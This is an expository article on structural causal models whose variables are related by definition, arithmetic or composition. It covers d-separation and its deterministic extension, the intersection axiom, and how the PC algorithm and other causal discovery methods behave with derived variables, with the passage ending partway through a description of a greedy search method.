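# Causal modelling with deterministically related and cross-level variables

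## What a structural causal model assumes about its variables

Causal modelling uses equations and graphs to describe which features of a system cause which others, and to predict what would happen if somebody changed one of them from outside. The field began in the 1920s with the American biologist and statistician Sewall Wright, and economists, epidemiologists, computer scientists and philosophers have since contributed to it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), two particularly influential books are *Causality*, by the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, by Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines.

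The standard tool for causal modelling is the structural causal model, a set of variables that each have an equation giving their value from other variables and background inputs. A modeller can replace any equation to represent a change from outside. This works well for variables such as rainfall, dosage and income, which can vary separately. But some variables fix others by arithmetic, definition or composition. For example, total cholesterol is the sum of several kinds of cholesterol, and a temperature in Fahrenheit follows from the same temperature in Celsius. A scientist may have good reasons to include variables related in this way in one model, but the standard rules then allow changes that are impossible.

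### Equations, graphs and interventions

Take a lawn in the early morning. Let R be 1 if it rained overnight and 0 if it did not. Let S be 1 if the sprinkler ran, on a timer with no link to the weather, and let W be 1 if the ground is wet. Rain falls on 30% of nights and the timer starts the sprinkler on half of them. The equations are:

- R = U₁
- S = U₂
- W = max(R, S)

The background inputs U₁ and U₂ stand for whatever determines the weather and the timer. They are independent and take the value 1 with probabilities 0.3 and 0.5, respectively. By the third equation, the ground is wet if it rained, if the sprinkler ran, or both. All the randomness in the model comes from the inputs; once they have values, the equations determine every other variable.

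| R | S | W | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.15 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.15 |

The causal graph has one node per variable and an arrow from each variable to every variable whose equation uses it. For the lawn, the graph is R → W ← S. R and S are the "parents" of W, and W is a "descendant" of both. The graph may not contain a cycle, a route along the arrows from a variable back to itself.

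An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves all the other equations unchanged. Suppose a neighbour hoses the lawn. This is do(W = 1), which replaces W = max(R, S) with W = 1. The equation for rain stays, so the probability of rain is still 0.3, and the wet ground is no evidence of rain. Now suppose nobody intervenes and we observe that the ground is wet. Rain falls before 30% of all mornings and the ground is wet on 65% of them, so the probability of rain given wet ground is 0.30/0.65, or about 0.46.

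### Reading independences off the graph

Two variables are independent if learning the value of one leaves the probabilities for the other unchanged. They are conditionally independent given Z if the same holds once Z is known: P(X, Y | Z) = P(X | Z) × P(Y | Z). Rain and sprinkler are independent, but they become dependent once the state of the ground is known. When the ground is wet, it certainly rained if the sprinkler did not run, but the probability of rain is back at 0.3 if the sprinkler ran.

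d-separation is the rule for reading such facts off the graph. A path is any chain of arrows linking two variables, whichever way the arrows point. A collider is a variable on the path where two arrows meet head to head. A set of variables Z blocks a path if either of these holds:

- the path contains a collider, and neither the collider nor any of its descendants is in Z
- the path contains a variable that is not a collider, and that variable is in Z

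Z d-separates X from Y if it blocks every path between them. In the lawn example, the only path between R and S is R → W ← S, where W is a collider. This path is blocked if Z is empty and open if Z contains W, which matches the numbers. To illustrate a non-collider, we can add a fourth variable for whether the garden steps are slippery, with an arrow into it from W. Conditioning on W blocks the path from rain through wet ground to slippery steps. Once we know the ground is wet, learning that it rained doesn't change the probability that the steps are slippery.

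The Markov condition requires every separation in the causal graph to correspond to an independence in the probabilities. Equivalently, each variable, given its parents, is independent of everything except its descendants. The condition is also equivalent to a formula for the joint probability, which for the lawn is P(R, S, W) = P(R) × P(S) × P(W | R, S). This gives 0.3 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.15 for the last row of the table. Pearl and Thomas Verma proved that the condition holds for any structural causal model without cycles whose background inputs are independent.

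Faithfulness is the converse of the Markov condition. It requires every independence in the probabilities to have a matching separation in the graph. The lawn example satisfies it, since the only independence among its three variables is between rain and sprinkler. When both conditions hold, the graph is a perfect map of the distribution. Faithfulness can fail if a drug raises blood pressure by one route and lowers it by another and the two effects cancel exactly. The usual defence of faithfulness is that such a cancellation would be a freak coincidence. For linear equations, Spirtes and colleagues proved that the parameter values producing such failures have measure zero, so values picked at random would almost never produce one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly treats faithfulness as a methodological rule for choosing between graphs, not as a truth about causation.

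### Where the variables have to be logically independent

These definitions depend on logic and meaning without mentioning either. *Intervention and Conditioning in Causal Bayesian Networks* (Galhotra and Halpern, 2024) uses a formal definition in which the equation for X is a function on the full product of the other variables' ranges, so it has to return a value for every combination, including those that never occur. Interventions can also set several variables at once, or all of them. The lawn has 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 joint settings, and the table contains four. The other four require an outside intervention, but they are coherent. A tarpaulin could keep the ground dry on a night with rain and the sprinkler running, and a bucket of water could wet it on a night with neither.

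Suppose we add a variable A, which is 1 if it rained or the sprinkler ran and 0 otherwise. A is a derived variable, meaning that its value is a function of other variables. The function is max(R, S), the same as for W, so the two variables would have identical columns in the table. But a tarpaulin cannot make A equal to 0 on a rainy night, because "it rained or the sprinkler ran" is true whenever it rained. Of the 16 joint settings of the four variables, eight are contradictory because A differs from max(R, S).

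Replacing equations has the same gap. Pearl calls the equations autonomous, meaning that "it is conceivable to change one such relationship without changing the others" (quoted in Galhotra and Halpern). But a modeller can write A = max(R, S) as though it were one more mechanism, then replace it with A = 0. The equations can still be solved, but for a night when it rained, the solution says that there was rain and also that there was neither rain nor sprinkling.

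The arrows also depend on joint settings. An arrow from X to Y means that changing X changes Y for at least one way of holding all the other variables fixed by intervention. In the original lawn model, rain passes this test because, with the sprinkler held off, switching the rain on and off changes whether the ground is wet. Once A is added, testing for an arrow from R to W requires holding both S and A fixed. If S is 0, A equals R, so R cannot change while A is fixed. If S is 1, R can change, but the ground is wet either way. The test therefore finds no arrow from rain to wet ground, and by the same reasoning none from the sprinkler. It finds none from A either, since fixing R and S fixes A, so adding this redundant variable leaves the wet ground with no causes in the model.

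Faithfulness fails in a way that the argument from coincidence does not cover. A model might replace the yes-or-no rain variable with the night's rainfall, recorded in both millimetres (M) and inches (I), and leave the sprinkler among the background inputs. Since M and I each determine the other, W is independent of I given M, and of M given I. A faithful graph must show both independences as d-separations. But no set of variables d-separates two variables joined by an arrow, so the graph can have no arrow between W and either M or I. W is then disconnected from the rainfall, and the Markov condition implies that wet ground is independent of rain, which is false. So these three variables have no perfect map among causal graphs. This failure does not depend on a delicate balance of effects, because the two independences hold whatever the chance of rain and whatever the timer does.

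The Markov condition has a similar qualification. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists variables that are not "appropriately distinct" among the cases where the condition fails, such as two sums that are correlated because they share a term, without any causal relation. The textbook *A Mathematical Introduction to Causality* (Forré and Mooij, 2025) likewise lists functional constraints as a separate source of correlation, alongside causation in either direction, feedback, common causes and selection bias.

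### Independent fixability

The philosopher James Woodward turned the requirement into an explicit condition, independent fixability. A set of variables V₁, …, Vₙ satisfies this condition if and only if, for every choice of values v₁, …, vₙ, with each vᵢ taken from the range of Vᵢ, it is possible to set V₁ = v₁, …, Vₙ = vₙ together by separate interventions. A combination is impossible in this sense if logic, definition, mathematics or composition rules it out, or if it conflicts with supervenience, the relation in which a higher-level variable cannot differ without a difference in some lower-level one. A combination that is merely impractical still counts as possible. Dong, in *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice*, repeats Woodward's example of doubling the distance from the earth to the moon. Nobody can do this, and perhaps no physically possible process could do it cleanly,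 yet Newtonian mechanics gives a definite answer about how the tides would change.

The condition concerns the modeller's choice of variables. For the same lawn, {R, S, W} satisfies it but {R, S, A} does not. *Actual causation and the art of modeling* (2011) gives the example of a speaker called Martha. If one variable records whether she says "hello" and another records whether she says it loudly, setting the first to "no" and the second to "yes" is meaningless. A single variable with the values silent, soft and loud covers the same possibilities and has no meaningless settings.

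A modeller can also make the opposite mistake. Suppose Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle, and a single variable is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. The variable must take exactly one of these values, so the model cannot represent both rocks hitting, or neither, and it allows no intervention on one hit separately from the other. Alternatives that exclude one another should therefore go in one variable, and things that can vary separately should go in separate variables. *The Problem of Variable Choice* (Woodward 2015) also starts from the idea that some choices of variables serve causal analysis better than others.

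The standard framework has no test for whether the variables are well chosen. Under Woodward's 2003 definition, which Dong sets out, an ideal intervention on X with respect to Y removes X from the control of its usual causes, affects Y only through X, and is independent of anything that causes Y by another route. Dong points out that this definition presupposes variables with no logical or other non-causal relations among them. In the lawn example, switching A from 0 to 1 requires someone to start the sprinkler or bring on rain. Each of these wets the ground in its own right, so no intervention on A meets the second requirement. Causal discovery, the attempt to recover a graph from data, relies on the same presupposition. According to *Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (2026), the typical set-up assumes that every variable has its own do( ) intervention, though variables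 in real data often have no clearly defined one.

Philosophers disagree about whether the condition should apply to models that contain both a higher-level variable and its lower-level basis. Woodward himself, in *Modeling Interventions in Multi-level Causal Systems* (2022), rejects the requirement that an intervention on the higher-level variable leave the lower-level variable unchanged.

### Four kinds of non-causal determination

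Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, sort the relations that cause this trouble into four kinds.

- Part and whole: with only two kinds of cholesterol in play, LDL and HDL, nobody can have 120 milligrams per decilitre of the first, 70 of the second and a total of 180, because the parts add up to 190.
- Change of units: a patient's weight in pounds and her weight in kilograms fix each other completely.
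- Mathematical definition: a point on a plane has Cartesian coordinates x and y, and also polar coordinates, its distance from the origin and its angle. The point at x = 3, y = 4 lies at distance 5, and no one can move it to distance 10 while x and y stay as they are.
- Macro on micro: the velocities of the molecules in a gas (micro-variables) fix its temperature (a macro-variable, meaning a coarser variable that is a function of detailed ones). Many different arrangements of velocities give the same temperature, so the determination runs one way only.

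In this formalism, a model includes a set of permitted joint settings of its variables. A standard structural causal model is the special case in which every joint setting is permitted and every variable inside the model has an equation.

Adding a hidden common cause may not be enough to handle such relations inside the standard framework, as an example in *Phenomenological Causality* (2022) shows. Four activities fill a person's day, so their hours always sum to 24, and over many days the four variables are correlated. Adding a fifth node for the person's decision, with an arrow to each activity, would imply that an experimenter could set the four separately, but setting each to 7 hours would make a 28-hour day. It is also unclear what would count as an intervention on one activity, because moving an hour from the first activity to the second could equally be called an intervention on either.

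Determinism does not cause these problems. The equations of a structural causal model are already deterministic functions, and the lawn model works even though W = max(R, S) contains no noise. On Pearl's reading, all large-scale systems work this way, and probability enters only because the modeller has left out some causes. The problems depend on whether an intervention can break the relation between the variables. Forré and Mooij describe a thermometer whose needle points up exactly when the sun is up. Someone who sees the needle up can be certain that the sun is up. Pushing the needle up by hand breaks this perfect correlation, because the sun is still up only half the time.

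Faithfulness is stricter on this point than the rest of the framework, because an exact causal copy produces the same surplus independences as a change of units. Suppose a gauge registers rainfall without error and a valve wired to the gauge wets the ground. The probabilities could be the same as those for rainfall in millimetres and in inches. An experimenter could still distinguish the two cases by jamming the gauge on a rainy night and looking at the ground, whereas no experiment could change the rainfall in millimetres without changing it in inches.

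## Two numbers and their sum

X and Y are the results of two independent fair coin flips, each recorded as 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The derived variable S = X + Y is the number of heads. The example is small enough to check every intervention and independence by hand.

| X | Y | S | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/4 |

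X and Y have two values each and S has three, so independent fixability would require all 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 joint settings to be possible, but only the four in the table are.

### Setting the sum from outside

A modeller who treats S as an effect of the coins writes X = U₁, Y = U₂ and S = X + Y, which gives the graph X → S ← Y. This model is right for interventions on the coins alone. Turning the first coin to heads, do(X = 1), leaves the second coin fair and makes S equal to 1 + Y, so S is 1 or 2 with equal probability.

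An intervention that includes S can produce an impossible result. The intervention do(X = 1, Y = 1, S = 0) replaces all three equations, and the new equations have a solution in which both coins show heads and the number of heads is zero. As with the impossible cholesterol total that Beckers and colleagues describe, the model allows this setting because it treats addition as one more mechanism.

The error for do(S = 2) is easier to overlook, because we can make the number of heads equal 2 by turning both coins to heads. But the standard rule replaces only the equation for S. The coins stay fair, so the model predicts that X is still 1 with probability 1/2. In three cases out of four, its solution combines a sum of 2 with at least one coin showing tails. The prediction would be correct for an electronic counter wired to the coins if someone forced its display to read 2, but it is wrong for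 the sum.

Reversing the arrows corrects interventions on S but makes interventions on X go wrong. Suppose the modeller draws S first, with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 for the values 0, 1 and 2. If S is 0 or 2, X equals S/2. If S is 1, a fresh coin flip decides X. Y is then S − X. These equations reproduce the table exactly, and do(S = 2) now sets both coins to heads, as it should. But do(X = 1) does not change S, so in the quarter of cases where S is 0, the last equation gives Y the impossible value −1.

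A more detailed notation for interventions helps with part of this. Mooij (2026), in *Causal Reasoning with Bipartite Graphical Causal Models*, has the modeller name the equation that an intervention replaces, as well as the variable and its new value. His main example is a bathtub with the tap running and the drain open, in which the water has settled at a constant depth. Three procedures could hold the depth at some other level:

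- Cutting the side of the tub down to that height, so that it overflows, changes both the pressure at the drain and the flow through it.
- Disabling the drain and rerouting the inflow to the outflow, once the water has reached that height, changes the pressure but not the flow.
- Sealing the tub at that height and keeping it completely full changes neither.

Each procedure overrides a different equation, so "set the depth to this level" is not a complete description of an intervention.

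In this notation, a modeller can express two legitimate ways of fixing the sum of the coins at 1. One replaces the equation for X, so that the first coin is always opposite to the second, and the other replaces the equation for Y. (Fixing the sum at 2 requires replacing both, because if one coin landed tails, the other would have to equal 2.) But the notation also lets the modeller replace S = X + Y. In the bathtub example, each of the three equations has a physical procedure that overrides it. No procedure overrides addition, so the modeller has to rule out that replacement explicitly.

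### A fourth variable

A set of variables that includes a derived variable can still have a perfect map. The only independence among X, Y and S is between the two coins when S is unknown. S depends on each coin, since learning that X is 1 raises the probability that S is 2 from 1/4 to 1/2. The coins become dependent given S, because when S is 1 they must differ. The graph X → S ← Y has exactly this pattern, since S is a collider. So a graph can match every independence among its variables and still give a false answer about do(S = 2).

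Now add a noisy reading of the sum. Flip a third fair coin, N, independently of the others, and let Z = S + N. Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024), in *Factored Space Models*, which proposes an alternative to causal graphs, use the same construction with the average of a list of numbers in place of a sum. Three facts about Z matter here:

- Z is independent of (X, Y) given S. For someone who knows the sum, it makes no difference which coin showed heads.
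- Z is independent of S given (X, Y). Someone who knows both coins already knows the sum, so hearing it adds nothing.
- Z is not independent of X, Y and S taken together. The probability that Z is 3 is 1/8 overall, but it is 1/2 when S is 2 and zero otherwise.

Two graphs suggest themselves. Both satisfy the Markov condition, and each shows only one of the two conditional independences.

| Graph | Separates Z from (X, Y) given S | Separates Z from S given (X, Y) |
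|---|---|---|
| X → S ← Y, with S → Z | Yes | No |
| X → S ← Y, with X → Z ← Y | No | Yes |

In *Conditional Independence and Its Representations*, Pearl, Geiger and Verma (1989) describe a standard procedure for building graphs that can produce either graph. The modeller orders the variables and then finds, for each one, a minimal set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the remaining earlier ones. That set becomes its parents. If the order is X, Y, S, Z, both {S} and {X, Y} qualify as the parents of Z. Pearl and colleagues note that the choice is unique when every combination of values has positive probability, which is not the case here. The same ambiguity arises in algorithms that search for a graph in data.

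Experiments can answer only half of the question. An experimenter can hold the sum at 1, swap which coin shows heads, and find that Z does not change. But it is impossible to change the sum while holding both coins fixed.

### The intersection axiom

No other graph does better than these two, and the reason is a rule that graphs always obey and probabilities sometimes break. Write A ⊥ B | E for "A is independent of B given E", where the letters stand for sets of variables with no members in common. The literature works with five rules:

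- Symmetry: if A ⊥ B | E, then B ⊥ A | E.
- Decomposition: if A ⊥ (B, C) | E, then A ⊥ B | E.
- Weak union: if A ⊥ (B, C) | E, then A ⊥ B | (C, E).
- Contraction: if A ⊥ B | (C, E) and A ⊥ C | E, then A ⊥ (B, C) | E.
- Intersection: if A ⊥ B | (C, E) and A ⊥ C | (B, E), then A ⊥ (B, C) | E.

Every probability distribution obeys symmetry, decomposition, weak union and contraction. Intersection differs from contraction only in that its second premise also conditions on B. Verma and Pearl (1988), in *Causal Networks*, list intersection as a property of distributions whose probabilities are all strictly positive. If A ⊥ B | E instead means that E d-separates A from B, all five rules hold in every graph.

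To prove intersection, suppose that both premises hold in some graph but the conclusion fails. Then some path from a node in A to a node in B or C is open given E. The part of this path from its start in A to the first node in B or C is also open given E, because each node between its ends remains a collider or non-collider, as it was on the full path.

If the stopping point is in B, the shortened path has no nodes in C. Conditioning on C as well as E could close the path only if C contained a non-collider on it, so the path remains open given C and E. This contradicts the premise that C and E together separate A from B. If the stopping point is in C, the same argument works with B and C exchanged.

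For the coins, let A be {Z}, B be {X, Y}, C be {S}, and E be empty. A perfect map would have to represent both conditional independences as separations. By the intersection axiom, it would then separate Z from X, Y and S without conditioning on anything. The Markov condition would then make Z independent of the coins and their sum, but the probability that Z is 3 depends on them. So no causal graph is a perfect map of these four variables.

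The proof doesn't require the four variables to be the only nodes in the graph, so it still holds if the graph also includes a node for the noise N or any number of hidden causes. Rainfall measured in both millimetres and inches fails for the same reason, with the wet ground in place of Z.

### Why probabilities can break the rule

If coin results x and y and a sum s have a nonzero probability of occurring together, then P(z | x, y, s) = P(z | s), because Z is independent of the coins given the sum. Also, P(z | x, y, s) = P(z | x, y), because Z is independent of the sum given the coins. Therefore P(z | s) = P(z | x, y) for every such combination.

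If all 12 combinations could occur, this equation would link every value of the sum to every pair of coin results. Z would then have the same distribution in all of them, so it would be independent of the coins and their sum. But only four combinations occur: two tails with a sum of 0, each of the two mixed results with a sum of 1, and two heads with a sum of 2. These form three groups with no links between them, so Z can have a different distribution in each. Its average is 0.5 with no heads, 1.5 with one and 2.5 with two.

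Intersection would hold again if the count of heads contained occasional errors. Suppose a clerk records the number of heads, but one time in a thousand writes one of the two wrong values at random. Let Z now be the clerk's figure plus N. Every combination of coins and recorded figure then has positive probability, so intersection must hold. It does because one of its premises is now false. Even when both coins are known, the clerk's figure gives further information about Z, since it shows whether the clerk made an error.

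This is a reasonable defence of the positivity assumption for measurements and copies, because real instruments make mistakes and an exact copy is an idealisation. It fails for the sum itself, because a figure that sometimes differs from X + Y is only a record of the sum. The sum always equals X + Y, so the zeros in the table are exact.

### D-separation

Researchers on graphical models noticed early that deterministic nodes bring additional independences. Verma and Pearl let the modeller mark a node as deterministic, meaning that its parents fix its value. They describe an extension of d-separation that also blocks a path when the conditioning set determines a node on it. Geiger, Verma and Pearl set out a version of this rule, called D-separation with a capital D, in *Identifying Independence in Bayesian Networks* (1990).

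The rule needs a definition of what a conditioning set fixes. The set fixes its own members, and it fixes any deterministic node whose parents it fixes. Applying this repeatedly gives the full list. In the restatement of the 1990 definition by Mooij, the set D-separates two nodes outside it if every path between them contains at least one of the following:

- a collider that is not in the set and has no descendant in it
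- a non-collider between the two ends that is in the set
- a fork (a node with both of its arrows on the path pointing away from it) that the set fixes
- an end node that the set fixes

The rule needs no separate clause for a node in the middle of a chain, with one arrow coming in and one going out. If the set fixes such a node without containing it, the set also fixes the node's parent on the path. Following these parents back along the path leads to a member of the set, a fork or an end node, each of which already blocks the path. Mooij also proves that the rule is equivalent to ordinary d-separation with every node that the set fixes added to the conditioning set, provided that a path also counts as blocked when one of its ends is in the enlarged set.

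In the graph X → S ← Y with S → Z, S is marked as deterministic. Conditioning on X and Y fixes S, which blocks every path between S and Z because S is an end node of each. Z is therefore independent of S given X and Y, by D-separation. Z is also separated from X and Y given S, by the ordinary rule, and is connected to all three variables when nothing is conditioned on. A check of every pair of variables and every conditioning set confirms that D-separation on the marked graph gives exactly the independences that hold among these four variables. This is possible because D-separation, unlike d-separation, does not satisfy the intersection axiom.

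This conflicts with a remark by Garrabrant and colleagues, who write that D-separation "does not cover this case". In their example, a list of numbers determines its average, and Z is the average plus noise. Conditioning on the list fixes the average, which is an end node of every path between the average and Z. The 1990 definition therefore makes the two D-separated, as they should be. The remark would be correct for a rule that applied only to the nodes between the ends of a path, because the single arrow from the average to Z has no such nodes and would stay open.

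The 1989 paper by Pearl and colleagues gives a separate reason for counting the end nodes. It represents a deterministic node by an explicit assumption that, given its parents, the node is independent of all other variables, including those later in the order. For S, this means that Z and S are independent given the coins. The paper also reports a theorem that D-separation finds every independence that follows from such assumptions. If D-separation ignored end nodes, it would miss one of the assumptions, and the theorem would be false.

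The 1989 wording has a flaw of its own. It requires that an open path contain no node that the conditioning set determines, but a set trivially determines its own members. Taken literally, this would block X → S ← Y when S is in the set, although the coins are dependent given their sum. The 1990 clauses avoid the problem because they apply determination only to forks and end nodes.

*A Graph-Based Inference Method for Conditional Independence* describes an alternative, deterministic propagation, which changes the graph before checking it for independences. It replaces each arrow out of a deterministic node with arrows from that node's parents. In the coin example, this removes S → Z and draws X → Z ← Y. The new graph shows that Z is independent of S given the coins, but it no longer shows that Z is independent of the coins given S. The paper gives its own example where propagation would hide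 an independence. D-separation avoids this loss by keeping the original arrows and using the marks only when needed.

D-separation corrects only which independences we read from the graph. Marking S as deterministic does not change the equations, so the coins remain fair under do(S = 2).

### Independences that depend on the function

Garrabrant and colleagues also claim, more generally, that some variables are independent without being D-separated. This is correct, although the average doesn't illustrate it. A simpler example is a card drawn at random from four, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let Q be the label, and let X and Y now be its first and second digits. Q determines both digits, so a natural graph is X ← Q → Y with X and Y marked as deterministic. The digits are independent, since each of the four combinations has probability 1/4. But when we condition on nothing, none of Q, X and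 Y is fixed, so the path is open and X and Y are not D-separated.

No rule that uses only the arrows and the marks could do better. Suppose we replace the second digit with M, the larger of the two digits. The graph is then X ← Q → M, with the same marks as before, but X and M are dependent because M must be 1 whenever X is 1. A rule that declared the two ends independent would be right about the two digits but wrong about X and M, so a rule that avoids false statements has to leave independence undecided in both cases.

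The modeller could instead define the label as a function of the digits, with the graph X → Q ← Y. This graph implies that the digits are independent. They are also trivially independent given Q, because the label fixes both of them, but the graph doesn't imply this. Conditioning on Q opens the collider, and X and Y don't count as fixed under D-separation, because its rule for finding fixed variables goes only from parents to children.

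The remaining arrangements also fail. There can be no arrow between X and Y, since they are independent, and Q needs an arrow to or from each, since it depends on both. Unless Q is a collider, the path between X and Y is open when nothing is conditioned on, although X and Y are independent. So a pair and its two coordinates have no perfect map, even under D-separation. The sum does not have this problem because it discards information. A total of 1 leaves open which coin showed heads, so the coins are dependent given S.

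A related limit appears when someone works backwards from the sum. If a witness gives an unreliable report V of the second coin, the graph for the two coins becomes X → S ← Y → V. Anyone who knows S and X can find Y by subtraction, so V is independent of Y given S and X. D-separation misses this independence because Y has no parents in the graph, so the rule never counts Y as fixed and leaves the arrow from Y to V open.

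If S were the larger of the two coin values instead of their sum, the graph and the marks would be the same, and D-separation would correctly leave the arrow open. This is because knowing that the larger value is 1 and that the first coin shows heads gives no information about the second coin. The completeness theorem for D-separation is consistent with these misses, because it covers only what follows from the listed independences and from the fact that certain nodes are functions of their parents, without specifying which functions. Factored space models define each variable as an explicit function of independent components, so the difference between a sum and a maximum is part of the model.

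## Search algorithms given a variable computed from another

Causal discovery methods usually have to recover the graph without experiments. Constraint-based algorithms, a large family of these methods, look for independences in the data and choose a graph whose d-separations match them. This relies on faithfulness, which fails when some variables determine another. PC, the best-known constraint-based algorithm, can then remove the edge between a variable and its only cause.

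### The PC algorithm

PC takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour. It works as follows:

1. Join every pair of variables with a link that has no arrowhead.
2. Delete the link between any two variables that are independent. Then delete links between pairs that are independent given one other variable, then given two, and so on. The conditioning variables always come from the current neighbours of one member of the pair.
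3. Wherever A and C are both linked to B but not to each other, look up the set that separated A from C. If B is not in it, B is a collider, so draw A → B ← C.
4. Add any further arrows needed to avoid cycles and extra colliders.

In the lawn example, rain (R) and the sprinkler (S) are independent, so PC deletes the edge between them. Because the separating set is empty, PC identifies wet ground (W) as a collider and correctly returns R → W ← S.

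PC often has to leave some links without arrowheads. The graphs X → Y → Z, X ← Y ← Z and X ← Y → Z imply the same d-separations, so PC returns X – Y – Z for all three. A set of graphs with the same d-separations is called a Markov equivalence class. PC returns the class that contains the true graph if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold, there are no hidden common causes, and the data are unlimited.

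### A switch, a lamp and a light sensor

Let X be a switch that is on half the time, Y a lamp that is lit exactly when the switch is on, and Z a light sensor that reports the state of the lamp correctly 90% of the time. The true graph is X → Y → Z, and Y is a one-to-one function of X. Günther, Ninad and Runge (2023), in *Causal discovery for time series from multiple datasets with latent contexts*, use the same graph to show how PC fails. Its tests give these results:

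| Pair | Given | Result | Link |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, Y | nothing | dependent | stays |
| X, Z | nothing | dependent | stays |
| Y, Z | nothing | dependent | stays |
| X, Y | Z | dependent | stays |
| X, Z | Y | independent | deleted |
| Y, Z | X | independent | deleted |

PC is right to delete X–Z, because the switch affects the sensor only through the lamp, but wrong to delete Y–Z. It deletes Y–Z because the switch's position determines the lamp's state, so once we know the position, knowing the state gives no further information about the sensor. PC returns X – Y with Z unconnected. By the Markov condition, this graph implies that the sensor is independent of the lamp, although the sensor has a 90% chance of reporting light when the lamp is lit and a 10% chance when it is dark.

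PC deletes the same two links even when the function isn't one-to-one. Suppose we replace the switch with a dial that has ten positions, and the lamp is lit in the top five. The dial's position still determines whether the lamp is lit, but each state of the lamp is compatible with five positions.

The lawn example has the same problem if we add the steps and let wet ground make them slippery with some probability. PC deletes the links from the steps to rain and to the sprinkler, because the steps are independent of both given the state of the ground. Rain and the sprinkler together determine the state of the ground, so PC also deletes the link between the ground and the steps. For the same reason, it disconnects the noisy reading of the number of heads from the coins and their sum.

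Li, Dai and colleagues (2024) found this failure in US census data in *On Causal Discovery in the Presence of Deterministic Relations*. They ran PC on 3,000 records with five variables: age, sex, occupation, annual income and adjusted annual income. The adjustment factor is constant within a year and all the records came from 2021, so adjusted income was a fixed multiple of annual income. PC linked the two incomes only to each other, so its graph implies that income is unrelated to age, sex and occupation.

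### Leaving out variables or tests

The simplest fix is to drop the computed variables before the search. Yang, Ghassami and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Discovery in Linear Structural Causal Models with Deterministic Relations*, credit Scheines and colleagues (1996) with a version of this. This approach can recover the graph of the remaining variables, but someone has to decide which variables to drop. The data can't determine that choice for two coins, X and Y, and their sum, S, because any one of the three can be computed from the other two. PC finds X → Z ← Y if S is dropped, but Y – S – Z if X is dropped.

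Another option is to keep every variable but have the search disregard an independence whenever the conditioning set determines one of the two variables being tested. Glymour (2007) proposed a procedure like this. To find the deterministic relations, Luo (2006) added further independence tests to PC, and Mabrouk and colleagues (2014) combined independence tests with a greedy search that has special rules for deterministic variables. Conditional entropy can also detect these relations. It measures the uncertainty left in one variable once others are known, and it is zero exactly when they determine that variable.

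Ignoring these tests gives the correct links, X – Y – Z, in the version with the dial. The search ignores the independence of lamp and sensor given the dial, but accepts the independence of dial and sensor given the lamp, because the lamp does not fix the dial. With the on-off switch, the switch and the lamp each fix the other, so the search ignores both independences and keeps a false link between switch and sensor. Li and colleagues point out that none of this earlier work proves which graphs its methods can identify.

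Lemeire and colleagues (2012) call the underlying pattern information equivalence. X and Y are information equivalent with respect to Z if Z depends on each of them, but is independent of X given Y and of Y given X. (The definition also allows conditioning on a further set of variables throughout.) The two conditional independences satisfy the premises of the intersection axiom, but its conclusion is false because Z depends on X and Y. A search that detects the pattern can report that Z is linked to X or to Y, without deleting both links or choosing between them. In the switch and lamp example, the independences don't justify a stronger conclusion.

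### Evidence beyond independence

Some methods use the shape of the distribution as well as its independences. *Inferring deterministic causal relations* (2012), by Daniušis, Janzing and colleagues, covers pairs of variables where one is an exact function of the other. It assumes that the function contains no information about the distribution of the cause. Suppose X is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and Y = X². Half of the values of Y then lie below 0.25. If Y were the cause, the function would be X = √Y, which is steepest near zero, where the values of Y are also concentrated. The method treats this coincidence as evidence for X → Y. Yang and colleagues note that the analysis does not work for linear relations, which have the same slope everywhere. This excludes most changes of unit, such as millimetres to inches.

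Yang and colleagues study linear models in which each variable is a weighted sum of other variables and independent background inputs, which they call sources. Most earlier work gives every variable a source of its own, so no variable can be an exact function of the others. Yang and colleagues require only that an effect contain at least one source that its direct cause lacks. The sum of two coins meets this requirement because it contains both coin flips and each coin contains only one. The lamp does not, because it has the same single source as the switch.

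If the sources are not normally distributed, independent component analysis can recover which sources each variable contains and in what proportions. A variable can be a parent of another only if its sources are a strict subset of the other's. Yang and colleagues derive necessary and sufficient conditions under which the data then determine every total causal effect among the observed variables, even with hidden common causes.

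The equation for Z, the noisy reading of the coins, can't be uniquely recovered from the data, because Z = S + N and Z = X + Y + N describe the same data. The sum S has an effect of 1 on Z in the first equation and no effect in the second.

### Choosing the graph with the fewest links

Li and colleagues instead propose choosing a graph with the fewest links among those that satisfy the Markov condition. They assume that only the true equivalence class has this minimum number, a condition known as the sparsest Markov representation. They prove that, under further mild conditions and with enough data, an exact search for the best-scoring graph returns the true class if and only if this assumption holds.

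Choosing the graph with the fewest links works for the lawn with slippery steps. The true graph has three links, R → W ← S and W → steps, while a graph with arrows to the steps from rain and the sprinkler instead of from W would have four. The case of the switch and the lamp remains ambiguous, because X – Y – Z and Y – X – Z both satisfy the Markov condition with two links.

For larger graphs, Li and colleagues give a general condition for a minimal set of variables linked by one deterministic relation, such as height, weight and body mass index (BMI). The links from this set to an outside variable are identifiable only if the number of members that directly cause the outside variable is less than the size of the set minus one. A set of three therefore allows at most one direct cause. When the relation is linear, this is because one pair of direct causes can be rewritten as another. If S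 = X + Y, an outside variable equal to 2Y + 3S plus noise also equals 3X + 5Y plus noise, and both versions need two arrows.

Exact search is expensive. There are 543 possible causal graphs on four variables and about 4 × 10¹⁸ on ten, and although good algorithms avoid checking them all, their running time still grows steeply. Li and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid, Determinism-aware Greedy Equivalent Search (DGES):

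1. Find the minimal deterministic sets by checking whether a regression of one variable on others leaves almost no residual variance.
2. Run a greedy search on all the variables, adding and removing one link at a time, but disregard any independence that arises because the conditioning set fixes a member of the pair.
3. Run an exact search on the deterministic variables and their neighbours to remove surplus links.

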